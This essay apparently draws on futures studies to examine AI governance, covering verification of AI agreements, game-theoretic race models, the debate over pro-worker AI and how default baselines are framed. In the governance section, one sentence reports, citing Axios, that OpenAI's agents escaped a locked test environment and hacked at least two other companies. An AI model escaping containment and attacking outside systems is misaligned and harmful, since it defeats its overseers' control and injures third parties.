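# Probable and possible futures in AI governance: using forecasts of the likely path to decide what to change

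## Possible, probable and preferable futures

Futures studies, the study of ideas about what may happen, distinguishes possible futures, which could come about, from probable futures, which are likely to, and preferable futures, which somebody would welcome. The distinction matters in AI governance because many measures are feasible with current engineering but unlikely to happen under present incentives. Incentives here are the gains and losses that each firm, state, official or voter faces from each available choice. A forecast of the likely path can help to show where a law, a treaty or another deliberate act would change it. Such forecasts can also mislead, even when they predict the outcome correctly.

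Verifying international agreements on AI is one example. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of very powerful models, each would want evidence that the other was complying. That evidence might come from on-site inspections, remote sensing or mechanisms inside the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that minimal versions of verification could be ready in months and more robust ones in a few years, provided that a national government makes the work a priority. It also warns that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make verification much harder.

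*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the open technical problems in verification and reports that most of them had received little or no attention as of early 2025. The problems are unusual because chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all collude against an outside inspector at their government's direction, which ordinary computer security seldom has to plan for. Funding was also small. One family of chip-based guarantees received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and funding announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms that would serve verification, among other purposes, was expected to add $2 million to $10 million.

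The Abu Dhabi company G42 has since announced a voluntary pilot of cryptographic tracking and end-user checks, described in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026). The pilot, announced in February 2026, is meant to assure American officials that nobody is gaining improper access to G42's US-designed chips. G42 needs American approval to buy those chips, so it has a strong incentive to pass the test, whereas a state hiding a forbidden training run would have strong reason to defeat it. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies, including many of the people best able to build tools for slowing AI development, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" asking the US government to help build those tools in case they become necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By August 2 the statement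 had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026), who described the signatories' concern as intense competitive pressure combined with the automation of AI research.

A forecaster would turn this case into a question with a definite answer, such as whether, by the end of 2029, two rival governments will be running a verification system that both accept. The forecaster would then estimate a probability by looking at budgets, the pace of diplomacy and who gains from the work. A policymaker can do little with that probability alone. If it is low, the policymaker needs to know why, whether a research programme would raise it and by how much, and what else the same money could buy. The estimate of months to a few years does not answer the forecaster's question or the policymaker's, because it is conditional on a government making verification a priority and gives no probability that one will.

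AI governance means making and enforcing the rules, institutions and commitments that shape how people develop and use AI. Many different actors make these choices. Laboratories decide what to train and what to release. In July 2026, OpenAI paused its model training after its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Governments decide who may buy advanced chips, and may take on wider powers. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* noted that the Frontier Act, a bill two members of the US House introduced the same month, would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. International bodies can set standards and host negotiations, but they mostly rely on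 states for enforcement. Investors decide which firms can afford to compete. The public acts through votes, purchases and sometimes angry backlash. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists a backlash that produces broad bans on new data centres among its reasons for preparing policy early. None of these actors picks a future outright, and each acts on a guess about what the others will do.

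### Classes of future

The division into possible, probable and preferable futures goes back at least to the 1970s. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) cites Roy Amara's *The Futures Field* (1974) as one of its early statements. In 1978 the Canadian futurist Norman Henchey discussed four classes, these three plus "plausible". The classes are now usually drawn as a cone that widens from the present into the future. *How to visualise futures studies concepts* (Gall, Vallet and Yannou, 2022) traces the cone to a group in the US Department of Defense, probably in late 1986. Charles Taylor published that cone in 1990, with four scenarios running through it to 2025 and four "wild cards", improbable events with large effects, outside it. Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold put Henchey's classes into a cone in 1994, in an article on the future of health. Joseph Voros, then a foresight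 analyst at Swinburne University, began adapting their version in 2000 and kept adding to it.

Five of Voros's classes matter most here. The right-hand column applies each of them to the verification case, by way of illustration.

| Class | Voros's test | A future for AI verification |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | It might happen, perhaps only with knowledge that nobody has yet | A chip proves exactly what it computed, reveals nothing else, and resists tampering by any state |
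| Plausible | It could happen, given present understanding of physical laws and social processes | Two rival governments inspect each other's data centres |
| Probable | It is likely to happen, usually on current trends | Small grants and voluntary pilots continue, with no joint system |
| Projected | It extends the present in a single line, as business as usual | Spending grows at its recent rate and nothing else changes |
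| Preferable | Somebody judges that it ought to happen | The tools exist before any government needs them |

Voros adds two outer classes. "Preposterous" futures are those people dismiss as ridiculous or impossible, and "potential" futures include everything beyond the present moment, even what nobody has imagined. All the classes except the preferable are nested. The projected future is among the probable ones, every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible future is also possible. Preferable futures can fall in any class, since people may want anything from business as usual to something their neighbours think absurd. Because people also want different things, Gall and colleagues label the preferred future in their version of the cone with who prefers it and why. For example, a laboratory that expects to win a race and a state that expects to lose it can agree on what is probable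 but hope for opposite outcomes.

People sort futures into these classes in the present, and Voros treats the classes as subjective judgements about ideas. Two people may put the same idea in different classes, and one person may move it later. The standard example is the Moon landing. In *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios* (2001), Voros describes a landing as President Kennedy's preferred future in 1961, but merely possible because the knowledge it required did not yet exist. Engineers created that knowledge during the 1960s because a government wanted the landing and paid for the work. The landing became plausible, then probable, and happened in 1969. This example makes the method look good because it is a success, and nobody keeps a comparable list of preferred futures that governments paid for and never reached.

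Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, complains that practitioners often use the three terms interchangeably. Hancock (2019), in *We face alternative health futures*, uses "possible" for everything people can imagine, including *Star Trek*'s transporter beam. For AI governance, it is more useful to call a future possible only if known physical law and achievable engineering allow it, whether or not anyone will bring it about. This is close to Voros's definition of "plausible", but without the social half of his test. Laws and treaties act on social processes, so a definition that ruled out futures because today's institutions would not produce them would treat as fixed what an intervention might change.

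### Forecasts, scenarios and calibration

A probability forecast gives the chance that a specific event will have happened by a specific date. Eric Jantsch's 1967 definition, quoted in *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity*, was "a probabilistic statement, on a relatively high level of confidence about the future". Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) observe in *Forecasting AI Progress* that a forecast commonly needs a well-specified target that can be checked unambiguously if it is to be of much use. A probability for "AI governance will fail" would not be useful, because people could argue indefinitely about whether it had failed.

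Gruetzemacher and colleagues divide forecasting methods into two broad families, statistical and judgmental. Statistical methods extend measured trends. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world's best human player in 1997. Judgmental methods collect people's opinions through surveys, forecasting tournaments or prediction markets, where participants bet on outcomes. Much of AI governance has no comparable data to extend, so a forecast about an AI treaty, for example, rests mainly on judgment.

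A scenario is a description of a course of events that people use for thinking or planning, and it may have no probability attached. Scenarios usually come in sets, and their writers claim less confidence than forecasters do. The oil company Shell began using scenarios in the 1960s, and early users valued them as preparation for shocks such as the 1973 oil crisis. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, recommends scenarios for similar reasons, as a way to explore possible futures and make decisions that would work in several of them. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, cite the observation that scenario writers often avoid estimating probabilities, a practice that other analysts dispute.

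Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to plan with but less probable, because each added event also has to happen. The same is true of a business-as-usual projection. Hancock (2019) reports in *Futures thinking can pay off* that Jim Dator, a prominent futurist, used to say that the probable future is the least likely one. Arithmetic supports most of this claim. If a projection depends on ten trends, each with an independent 90% chance of continuing, the chance that all ten continue is about 35% (0.9^10), so the projection will probably be wrong somewhere. But "least likely" is an overstatement, because 35% may still be higher than the chance of any other future described in equal detail.

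Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen, for example. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten AI bills a 70% chance of passing. One defeat doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong, because about three are expected. If seven bills pass, the forecasts look well calibrated. If only five pass, the forecaster may have been overconfident or just unlucky. Even if 70% is exactly right for every bill, and the bills pass or fail independently, five or fewer will pass about 15% of the time. It takes many more than ten questions to distinguish overconfidence from bad luck. Calibration is also only part of forecasting skill. Someone who knows only that seven in ten such bills pass can be well calibrated by giving every bill a 70% chance, without any idea which ones will fail.

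### From a forecast to an act

Forecasts of this kind are meant to inform decisions. Amara and Salancik argue in *Forecasting* that futures forecasting differs from scientific prediction in purpose, not rigour, because a scientist predicts to test a model, while a futures researcher wants a model good enough to guide choices. In AI governance, an analyst moves from forecast to choice in four steps: forecasting the likely path, judging whether it is acceptable, looking for an act that would change it, and weighing that act's effect against its drawbacks.

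For verification, the forecast might be that small grants and pilots continue and that no two rival governments share a working system by 2030. Any such forecast assumes that some particular act does not happen, and the forecaster has to name that act, because "the default future" is otherwise ambiguous. It is doubtful whether anyone can forecast AI well enough for this purpose, and publishing the forecast may itself change the path. Voros, in *On the philosophical foundations of futures research*, describes a loop in which ideas about the future shape present decisions, and those decisions shape the future.

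Judging the likely path means asking whether a world without verification tools is acceptable. It is unclear whose judgement should count, since a government that never intends to sign an agreement loses little without such tools.

Candidate acts are easy to find. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), for example, proposes a dedicated verification project inside a national laboratory of the US Department of Energy. It is harder to tell whether such acts can change the path, or whether competition between firms and between states has already fixed it. Futures researchers tend to assume that they can. Amara's three premises for the field, in Voros's version, are that the future is not predetermined, that nobody can predict it, and that present choices influence it. Voros supports the first premise with the indeterminacy of quantum physics, but this support is weaker than it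 looks, because competition between companies could be quite predictable even if the behaviour of electrons is not.

The policymaker's last step is to weigh the value of an intervention's effect against the money and staff it requires and any side effects. If the laboratory project raised the chance of a working system from 10% to 25% (both figures are invented), its effect would be 15 percentage points. A forecast of what will happen does not by itself provide the 25% figure, and the policymaker may have good reason to distrust both figures. Fist and colleagues try to rely less on such numbers. One of their tests for any intervention is that it should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. They count work on verification among the measures that pass.

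## Why much that is technically possible is unlikely under current incentives

A verification system that two rival governments accept might never exist, either because nobody can solve the engineering problems or because nobody who could pay for it would gain enough from having it. These obstacles need separate evidence, because proving that the engineering works does not show that anyone would pay for the system.

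### How engineers show that something is possible

The engineer K. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, uses the term "exploratory engineering" for the study of what known physics would let people build, including machines nobody can make yet. The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, quotes him describing its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law".

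Drexler takes Konstantin Tsiolkovsky as his model, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. In Tsiolkovsky's equation, the speed a rocket gains equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its final mass. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second, ignoring air resistance. Liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen give an exhaust speed of roughly 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket has to start about 13 times as heavy as it finishes. With gunpowder, the exhaust speed is roughly 1 kilometre per second, so the rocket would have to start about 73,000 times as heavy as it finishes, which no builder could achieve.

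The first rocket reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky published his rocket equation, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). It was a V-2, which the German government had funded as a weapon during the Second World War. Nobody could have predicted from the equation that the war would happen or that one side would spend its money on rockets. The paper's other example of a successful forecast comes from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who was about 19 years early with communications satellites. Clarke proposed three satellites at fixed positions above the equator, which together could relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world. A satellite keeps a fixed position only if it circles the Earth in exactly the time the Earth takes to turn, which sets its height at about 36,000 kilometres.

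Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, wants people to do similar work on the technologies that advanced AI might bring, such as molecular nanotechology or self-replicating space probes. A researcher would define one technology concretely, state assumptions about the AI, such as how many systems there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control, and then estimate the time or resources those systems would need to develop it. The group could think of only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. The assumptions can be useful even if they don't describe future AI accurately. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much more capable ones could too. If they could not, the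 remaining question is which further abilities would make it possible.

Epoch AI admits that it selected its historical examples to make its point. Even a full list of failures would be hard to interpret, because some designs got the physics wrong and others merely found no buyer, and only the physics mistakes count against the method. A sound design shows that a path exists for someone with enough resources, but not when anyone will take it. Hanson accepts Drexler's physics but complains that the same analysis fits several more centuries of steady progress as well as it fits a sudden arrival. Around 2013, Hanson guessed that full nanotechnology was one to three centuries away at the pace of the previous 27 years. Stating assumptions about AI, as Epoch AI proposes, would show how far such a guess depends on who does the research, but would still leave out whether the people who control the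 AI want the technology built.

### A race that both teams could run safely

A good outcome can be unlikely even when no engineering problem stands in the way. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race to build the first powerful AI in which the teams may not choose complete safety, even though it is always available.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with e = 1 finds it as bad as a disaster.

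In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader takes complete precautions, the rival can make up the gap and win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.8. Winning that way is worth almost 0.8 to the rival. If it concedes, the leader succeeds for certain and the rival gets only 0.5, so it undercuts. The leader then lowers its safety to get back in front, the rival lowers its own again, and they continue until there is nothing to gain from undercutting.

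To find that point, compare the rival's two payoffs when the leader's safety is s. Undercutting gives it s − lead, and conceding gives it s × (1 − enmity). Undercutting pays if

s − lead > s × (1 − enmity), which simplifies to s > lead / enmity.

The leader can therefore set its safety no higher than lead / enmity, capped at 1. Here that is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 60%. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the rival's is 0.2. If both had stayed at s = 1, the leader would have got 1 and the rival 0.5, so the race lowers each side's expected payoff by 60%. Doubling the lead to 0.4, or halving enmity to 0.25, raises the leader's safety to 0.8 and cuts the probability of disaster to 20%.

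The derivation is sound, but the formula gives the safest stable outcome, and worse ones are possible. A losing team's safety level doesn't affect its own payoff, so the rival might settle at a lower level than it needs to and lead the leader to lower its own further.

Armstrong and colleagues then draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is small, a team gains more by cutting precautions than by being good at its work. When μ is large, skill decides the race. Applying their formulas with enmity at 0.5 gives these probabilities of disaster:

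| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 0.5 | Five teams, μ = 0.5 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% | 3% | 1% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger is never greater when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they have that information. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's other parameters. Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is a contest decided mainly by skill in which teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and the winner among five teams is seldom weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up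 is close, which is more likely when there are more teams.

The model is deliberately simple. Armstrong and colleagues mention that real teams may know capabilities only roughly, feel more enmity towards some rivals than others, misjudge their own safety, and reach an outcome gradually. The model also leaves out enforceable agreements between teams, punishment by governments, and harm to people outside the teams, who would presumably suffer in a disaster too. These omissions matter at least as much for policy. The 60% figure comes from invented inputs and is not an estimate for any real race.

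### Rivals who can respond to each other

Real companies can change speed when they see what their competitors do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low enough, permanent racing is stable and lasting restraint is not, and the reverse is true if the risk is high enough. In between, either can be stable, and both firms would generally prefer restraint.

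One numerical example shows how a firm can be stuck in that middle range. A firm with a small lead considers slowing to the pace of safety research, while its competitor will race whatever happens. Slowing down gives the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, and racing at once gives it 0.3448. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep it racing. The leader would slow down if the competitor would do the same after catching up. A forecaster who predicted a race between these firms could therefore be right, even though the race would depend only on what each firm expected of the other.

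Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models for a while before deploying them, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, information increased the danger. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut precautions, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use what they learn to respond to a breach. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology, finds that states compete less when they discover they are far apart and more when they discover they are close.

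*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates which motive contributes most to a race between AI laboratories. In its scenario, three laboratories have AI that already automates machine-learning engineering, and the race ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they take 69 months and the risk is 4.1%. They race partly because each bears only some of the danger that its speed adds, and partly because finishing early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. Removing the prize contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk, but the share depends on which motive is removed first, and the average over both orders is 65%. That average falls to 44% when the risk at full speed is 25%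 instead of 75%.

These figures illustrate a scenario, and Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also infers the pull of the prize rather than measuring it, by assuming that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into research and then making the contest just strong enough to produce that choice. At that speed, one more month of delay would lower the total hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the shared danger can explain forgoing a reduction of only 0.0075, so Gan attributes the rest to the contest. If laboratories race for another reason, such as each believing itself more careful than its competitors, the estimated pull of the prize would include the effect of that belief.

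The model is still useful for comparing policies. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster. Even a rule requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would lower the modelled risk only from 75% to 53.6%. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, all would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. But Gan points out that real releases come late, are partial and also help foreign rivals.

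### The case of pro-worker AI

The same gap appears in ordinary business decisions, where no catastrophe is at stake. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that AI could do much more for workers than it is on course to do. They define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". In their scheme, only technologies that create new tasks for people are unambiguously pro-worker. Tools that make workers or machines better at their present tasks have uncertain effects on wages, because higher output can lower prices. Automation makes existing expertise less valuable. "Expertise-levelling" tools, which let less expert workers do what only experts could do before, help those workers but expose the experts to competition.

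Existing tools are better evidence that such AI is feasible than any design on paper. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment and services company, built an assistant that compares photographs and other details of faulty equipment with a database of known problems and suggests repairs. Engineers check and correct its drafts. They reportedly write maintenance reports in half the time, although nobody has data on their wages. Software developers at a Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot that converts speech to text and back for couriers with impaired hearing. These couriers had been getting worse reviews because the job requires phone calls to customers. The tool closed that gap, and they then outperformed their hearing colleagues, who tended to have less experience.

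Acemoglu and colleagues think the market produces too few tools of this kind, though they concede that no authoritative estimates exist and that their evidence is anecdotal. The Brookings version of their paper says that market failures systematically lead to underinvestment, but the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, says only that they "may lead to" it.

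Some of those failures lie with the firms that buy AI. Managers in conflict with a union may want technology that makes them less dependent on its members. Firms also have a reason to automate the jobs of workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, even when the machines cost more than those workers would earn in other jobs. A hypothetical firm pays its workers $60 million a year, when they could earn $40 million elsewhere, and could replace them with machines for $50 million. Automating saves the firm $10 million but leaves the economy $10 million worse off, because $50 million is spent on machines to free labour worth $40 million in other jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at such well-paid tasks.

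Developers have their own reasons to favor automation. The leading AI companies have built their businesses on selling it to other companies, and start-ups often need those companies as customers or buyers. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology that treats machines exceeding all human abilities as the field's highest goal. Acemoglu told Axios (*Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI*, 2026) that visions of AI as a complement to people existed, but that the AI community never took them up. Automation may simply be more profitable because it works better, an explanation the economists mention but doubt is the whole story. They argue that AI is more useful as a collaborator partly because it is too unreliable to work alone, but that argument weakens as the systems become more reliable.

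Design choices can matter more than technical ability. One start-up's assistant gives cleaners with disabilities step-by-step prompts and checks the finished work by camera. Amazon uses an app called Flex to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two use similar underlying technology, but that the assistant's design supports workers' independence while Flex's supports central control. They do not know which design employers will find more profitable, and they acknowledge that employers might turn the cleaners' assistant into something like Flex.

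Another economist, Joshua Gans, objected to most of this. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a capability to more workers will tend to lower its price. Gans therefore sees a contradiction in asking one technology to both spread expertise and make it more valuable. Education also makes skills less scarce. Universal schooling ended the premium that literate people had earned when they were few, yet few people would call it bad for workers. Gans also doubts that anyone can predict which category a tool will fall into. An AI teaching aid might make teachers' expertise more valuable, or it might be expertise-levelling and let many more people teach well.

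The comparison with education is a stronger objection to the label than to the argument behind it, because Acemoglu and colleagues accept that a technology can fail their test and still be good for society. The difficulty of classifying tools is a more serious problem. The couriers' chatbot, for instance, lets more people do an existing task rather than creating a new one, so by the economists' own scheme it looks like expertise-levelling.

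Gans also asks what the market fails to price. With fossil fuels the answer was pollution, but he finds no clear equivalent for AI, and he calls the proposed policies a "laundry list" with no obvious connection to a cause. The firm in the example above is a partial answer, since it counts money it has merely taken from its workers as a saving. Nobody has shown how much of the investment in AI this explains. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) takes up Gans's critique and adds that planners lack the knowledge to pick technologies. It gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service.

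The three economists do not seem to have answered Gans directly, but Acemoglu gave a more specific account of one failure in a later paper, *The Humanist Review of AI*, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026). Businesses plan on the assumption that technology companies will offer them only automation, while technology companies build on the assumption that businesses want only automation. This is closer to what Gans asked for, because it identifies a mistake each side makes about the other that market prices would not correct.

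The February paper proposes nine policies, and several are easier to understand by looking at the decision each would change. Governments could use their purchasing power in health care and education to create demand. Public insurance programmes pay 43% of American health spending, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools, so officials will be choosing AI tools for these sectors whatever their views on how AI should affect workers. Another of the nine policies is to build the AI expertise they would need to choose well. Research grants and prizes would reward developers, and antitrust enforcement would help companies with other business models compete. Tax reform would change the relative cost of hiring people and buying software. Acemoglu has put the American tax advantage of automating at 20 to 25% of cost when a worker and a machine could do a job equally cheaply, according to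 Yeni Akit's *Daron Acemoğlu, Nature'a yazdı*, a Turkish newspaper's report on his article in *Nature*. The other three policies are a formal voice for workers in how employers use AI, legal protection against firms that train AI on workers' expertise without paying for it, and looser occupational licensing. Gans's complaint applies best to licensing, because Acemoglu and colleagues never name licensing rules among the causes of underinvestment.

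Public money has sped up the adoption of a feasible technology before. About 10% of American hospitals kept electronic health records when a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties, and nearly all did within a decade. Steering which kind of technology gets developed is harder. According to Broadband Breakfast's *MIT Professors Argue for ‘Pro Worker-AI’ Plan In New Paper* (2026), Johnson's example of a useful incentive was the $1 million prize that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA offered in 2004 for a self-driving car. That prize helped start an industry, but the industry's product replaces drivers. Acemoglu said at the launch, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), that government alone could not redirect AI and that industry researchers would have to change their priorities.

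### Finding the payoff to change

An analyst can use the same procedure for the race models and the pro-worker case. The analyst lists the actors, what each can choose, and what each gets from every combination of choices. The likely outcomes are those in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice, which game theorists call Nash equilibria. The analyst then varies one payoff at a time to see whether the outcome changes.

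In the two-team race, a rival facing a leader with complete precautions gets a payoff of 0.8 by undercutting and 0.5 by conceding. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no regulator, but we can add one that fines any team that wins with less than complete precautions. A fine worth more than 0.3 to the rival would remove its reason to undercut. If the regulator caught only half of the offenders, the fine would have to exceed 0.6. Better verification would therefore lower the fine needed to keep the race safe, which is a reason to fund it even if a treaty is unlikely. The regulator would have to detect the offence before any disaster and keep the penalty in force for as long as the race lasted.

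The mistaken expectations that Acemoglu describes call for a different policy. Suppose that a developer and a hospital each gain 3 if both plan for pro-worker tools, 2 if both plan for automation, and nothing if their plans do not match (again, the figures are invented). Both matching outcomes are stable because neither side gains by switching alone, so the two will stay with automation while each expects it from the other. A government could guarantee the developer more than 2 for building the pro-worker tool. Once the tool existed, the hospital would do better to plan for it, and the guarantee could end. But if other customers would buy automation, so that the developer could earn 4 from it whatever the hospital planned, the guarantee would have to exceed 4, and the developer would return to automation as soon as the guarantee ended. A policymaker therefore has to know which set of payoffs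 is closer to the truth before choosing between a temporary guarantee and a permanent one, and neither Gans nor the economists he criticises have the data to settle it.

The procedure also assumes that people respond to payoffs as the analyst does. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where paired volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference, and players' general attitudes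 to risk did not predict their choices.

Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice when their opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need a fresh test. The risk in their game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas the race models assume a shared disaster. Still, if laboratories behave at all like these players, raising the penalty for unsafe development might be less effective than the arithmetic above implies, and it might help more to show each laboratory that its rivals are being careful.

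## What "the default future" means

In Gan's model, laboratories that race run a 75% risk of catastrophe if nobody slows them down. A forecaster who expects governments to step in would give a lower figure, and either figure could be called the risk "by default". People use "the default future" to mean at least three things. One is the continuation of a measurable trend, such as the trend in computing power used for the largest models. Another is the no-new-policy future, in which existing laws stay in force and nobody adopts more. The third is the expected future, which includes the probable responses of governments and companies.

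Suppose a harm has a 30% chance of happening if governments do nothing and a 10% chance if they act, and they are equally likely to do either. The forecast is then 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. Acting lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, from 30% to 10%. A minister who mistakes the 20% forecast for the risk without action will think that acting lowers the risk by only 10 points.

The mistake gets worse as governments become more likely to act. If they have a 90% chance of acting, the forecast falls to 12%, and the same minister would conclude that acting is worth only 2 points. In general, the apparent benefit is the true benefit multiplied by the chance that nobody acts. A government could reject a useful policy because forecasters expected it to adopt that policy. An insurer pricing the risk, however, needs the expected figure and would overcharge by using 30%.

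Extending a trend raises a different problem, because past policy helped produce the trend. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A trend line for China's computing power since then already includes the effect of those controls, so extending it cannot show what would happen without them.

### A baseline fixed by law

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of bills for Congress by comparing them with a baseline. This baseline projects taxes and spending for ten years on the assumption that current law generally stays in place. If a tax cut is due to expire under current law, the baseline includes that expiration, even when nearly everyone in Washington expects Congress to extend the cut. CBO warns readers not to treat the baseline as a prediction.

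CBO's "current law" projections depart from the law as written in some places. Congress has told CBO to assume that large benefit programmes such as food stamps continue past their expiry dates, and that Social Security pays full benefits even after its trust fund runs out. CBO also estimates how households, companies and the Federal Reserve will behave under existing law, but it assumes that Congress alone will not respond.

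The tax and spending law of July 2025 shows how much depends on these choices. Many of Congress's 2017 tax cuts were due to expire at the end of 2025, and the new law extended them. CBO estimated that it would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, compared with current law. Senate Republicans used a baseline in which the tax cuts continued anyway, and by that measure the new law reduced deficits by a few hundred billion dollars. The two figures are consistent, but a voter would need to know the baseline behind each to understand what the law did.

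CBO's current-law baseline is a poor forecast when Congress is likely to change the law. But CBO doesn't have to guess what Congress will do, and it can measure rival bills against the same baseline. An analyst could write a similar baseline for AI that includes an enacted law whose duties begin in two years but leaves out a bill still in committee.

### The climate scenario that became "business as usual"

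Climate researchers had no such rule, and for years many of them treated a high-end scenario as the default. RCP8.5 is one of four "representative concentration pathways" that climate modellers used to project warming for the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. It has the heaviest fossil fuel use of the four, enough to trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. Its designers took it from the top tenth of the scenarios available in 2007. As *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out, nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely, so this did not mean that the world had a 10% chance of exceeding RCP8.5.

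*Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (Hausfather and Peters, 2020), a commentary in *Nature*, urged researchers to stop presenting this worst case as the most likely outcome. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (Mann, 2020). He linked the commentary to Hausfather's earlier argument that business as usual would cause about 3°C of warming, instead of the 3–5°C that people usually cited. Gavin Schmidt, another climate scientist, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but thought the change "not very substantive" (Schmidt, 2020, *BAU wow wow*). He had a point, since a new label would not identify the policies a scenario leaves out.

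Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, defended the scenario. Total emissions since 2005 had matched it to within 1%, and they judged it the best match up to 2050 under current and stated policies. They argued that using a lower scenario for the previous 15 years would assume emissions cuts that never happened (*'Worst-case' CO2 emissions scenario is best for assessing climate risk*, 2020). Hausfather and Peters answered that lower pathways fitted fossil fuel emissions better, but Schwalm and colleagues were not persuaded (*Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, 2020). A running total is a weak test because it changes slowly, and pathways that later diverge widely can look alike for 15 years. The two sides also cared about different periods, and a scenario can be a reasonable guide to 2050 but a bad one to 2100.

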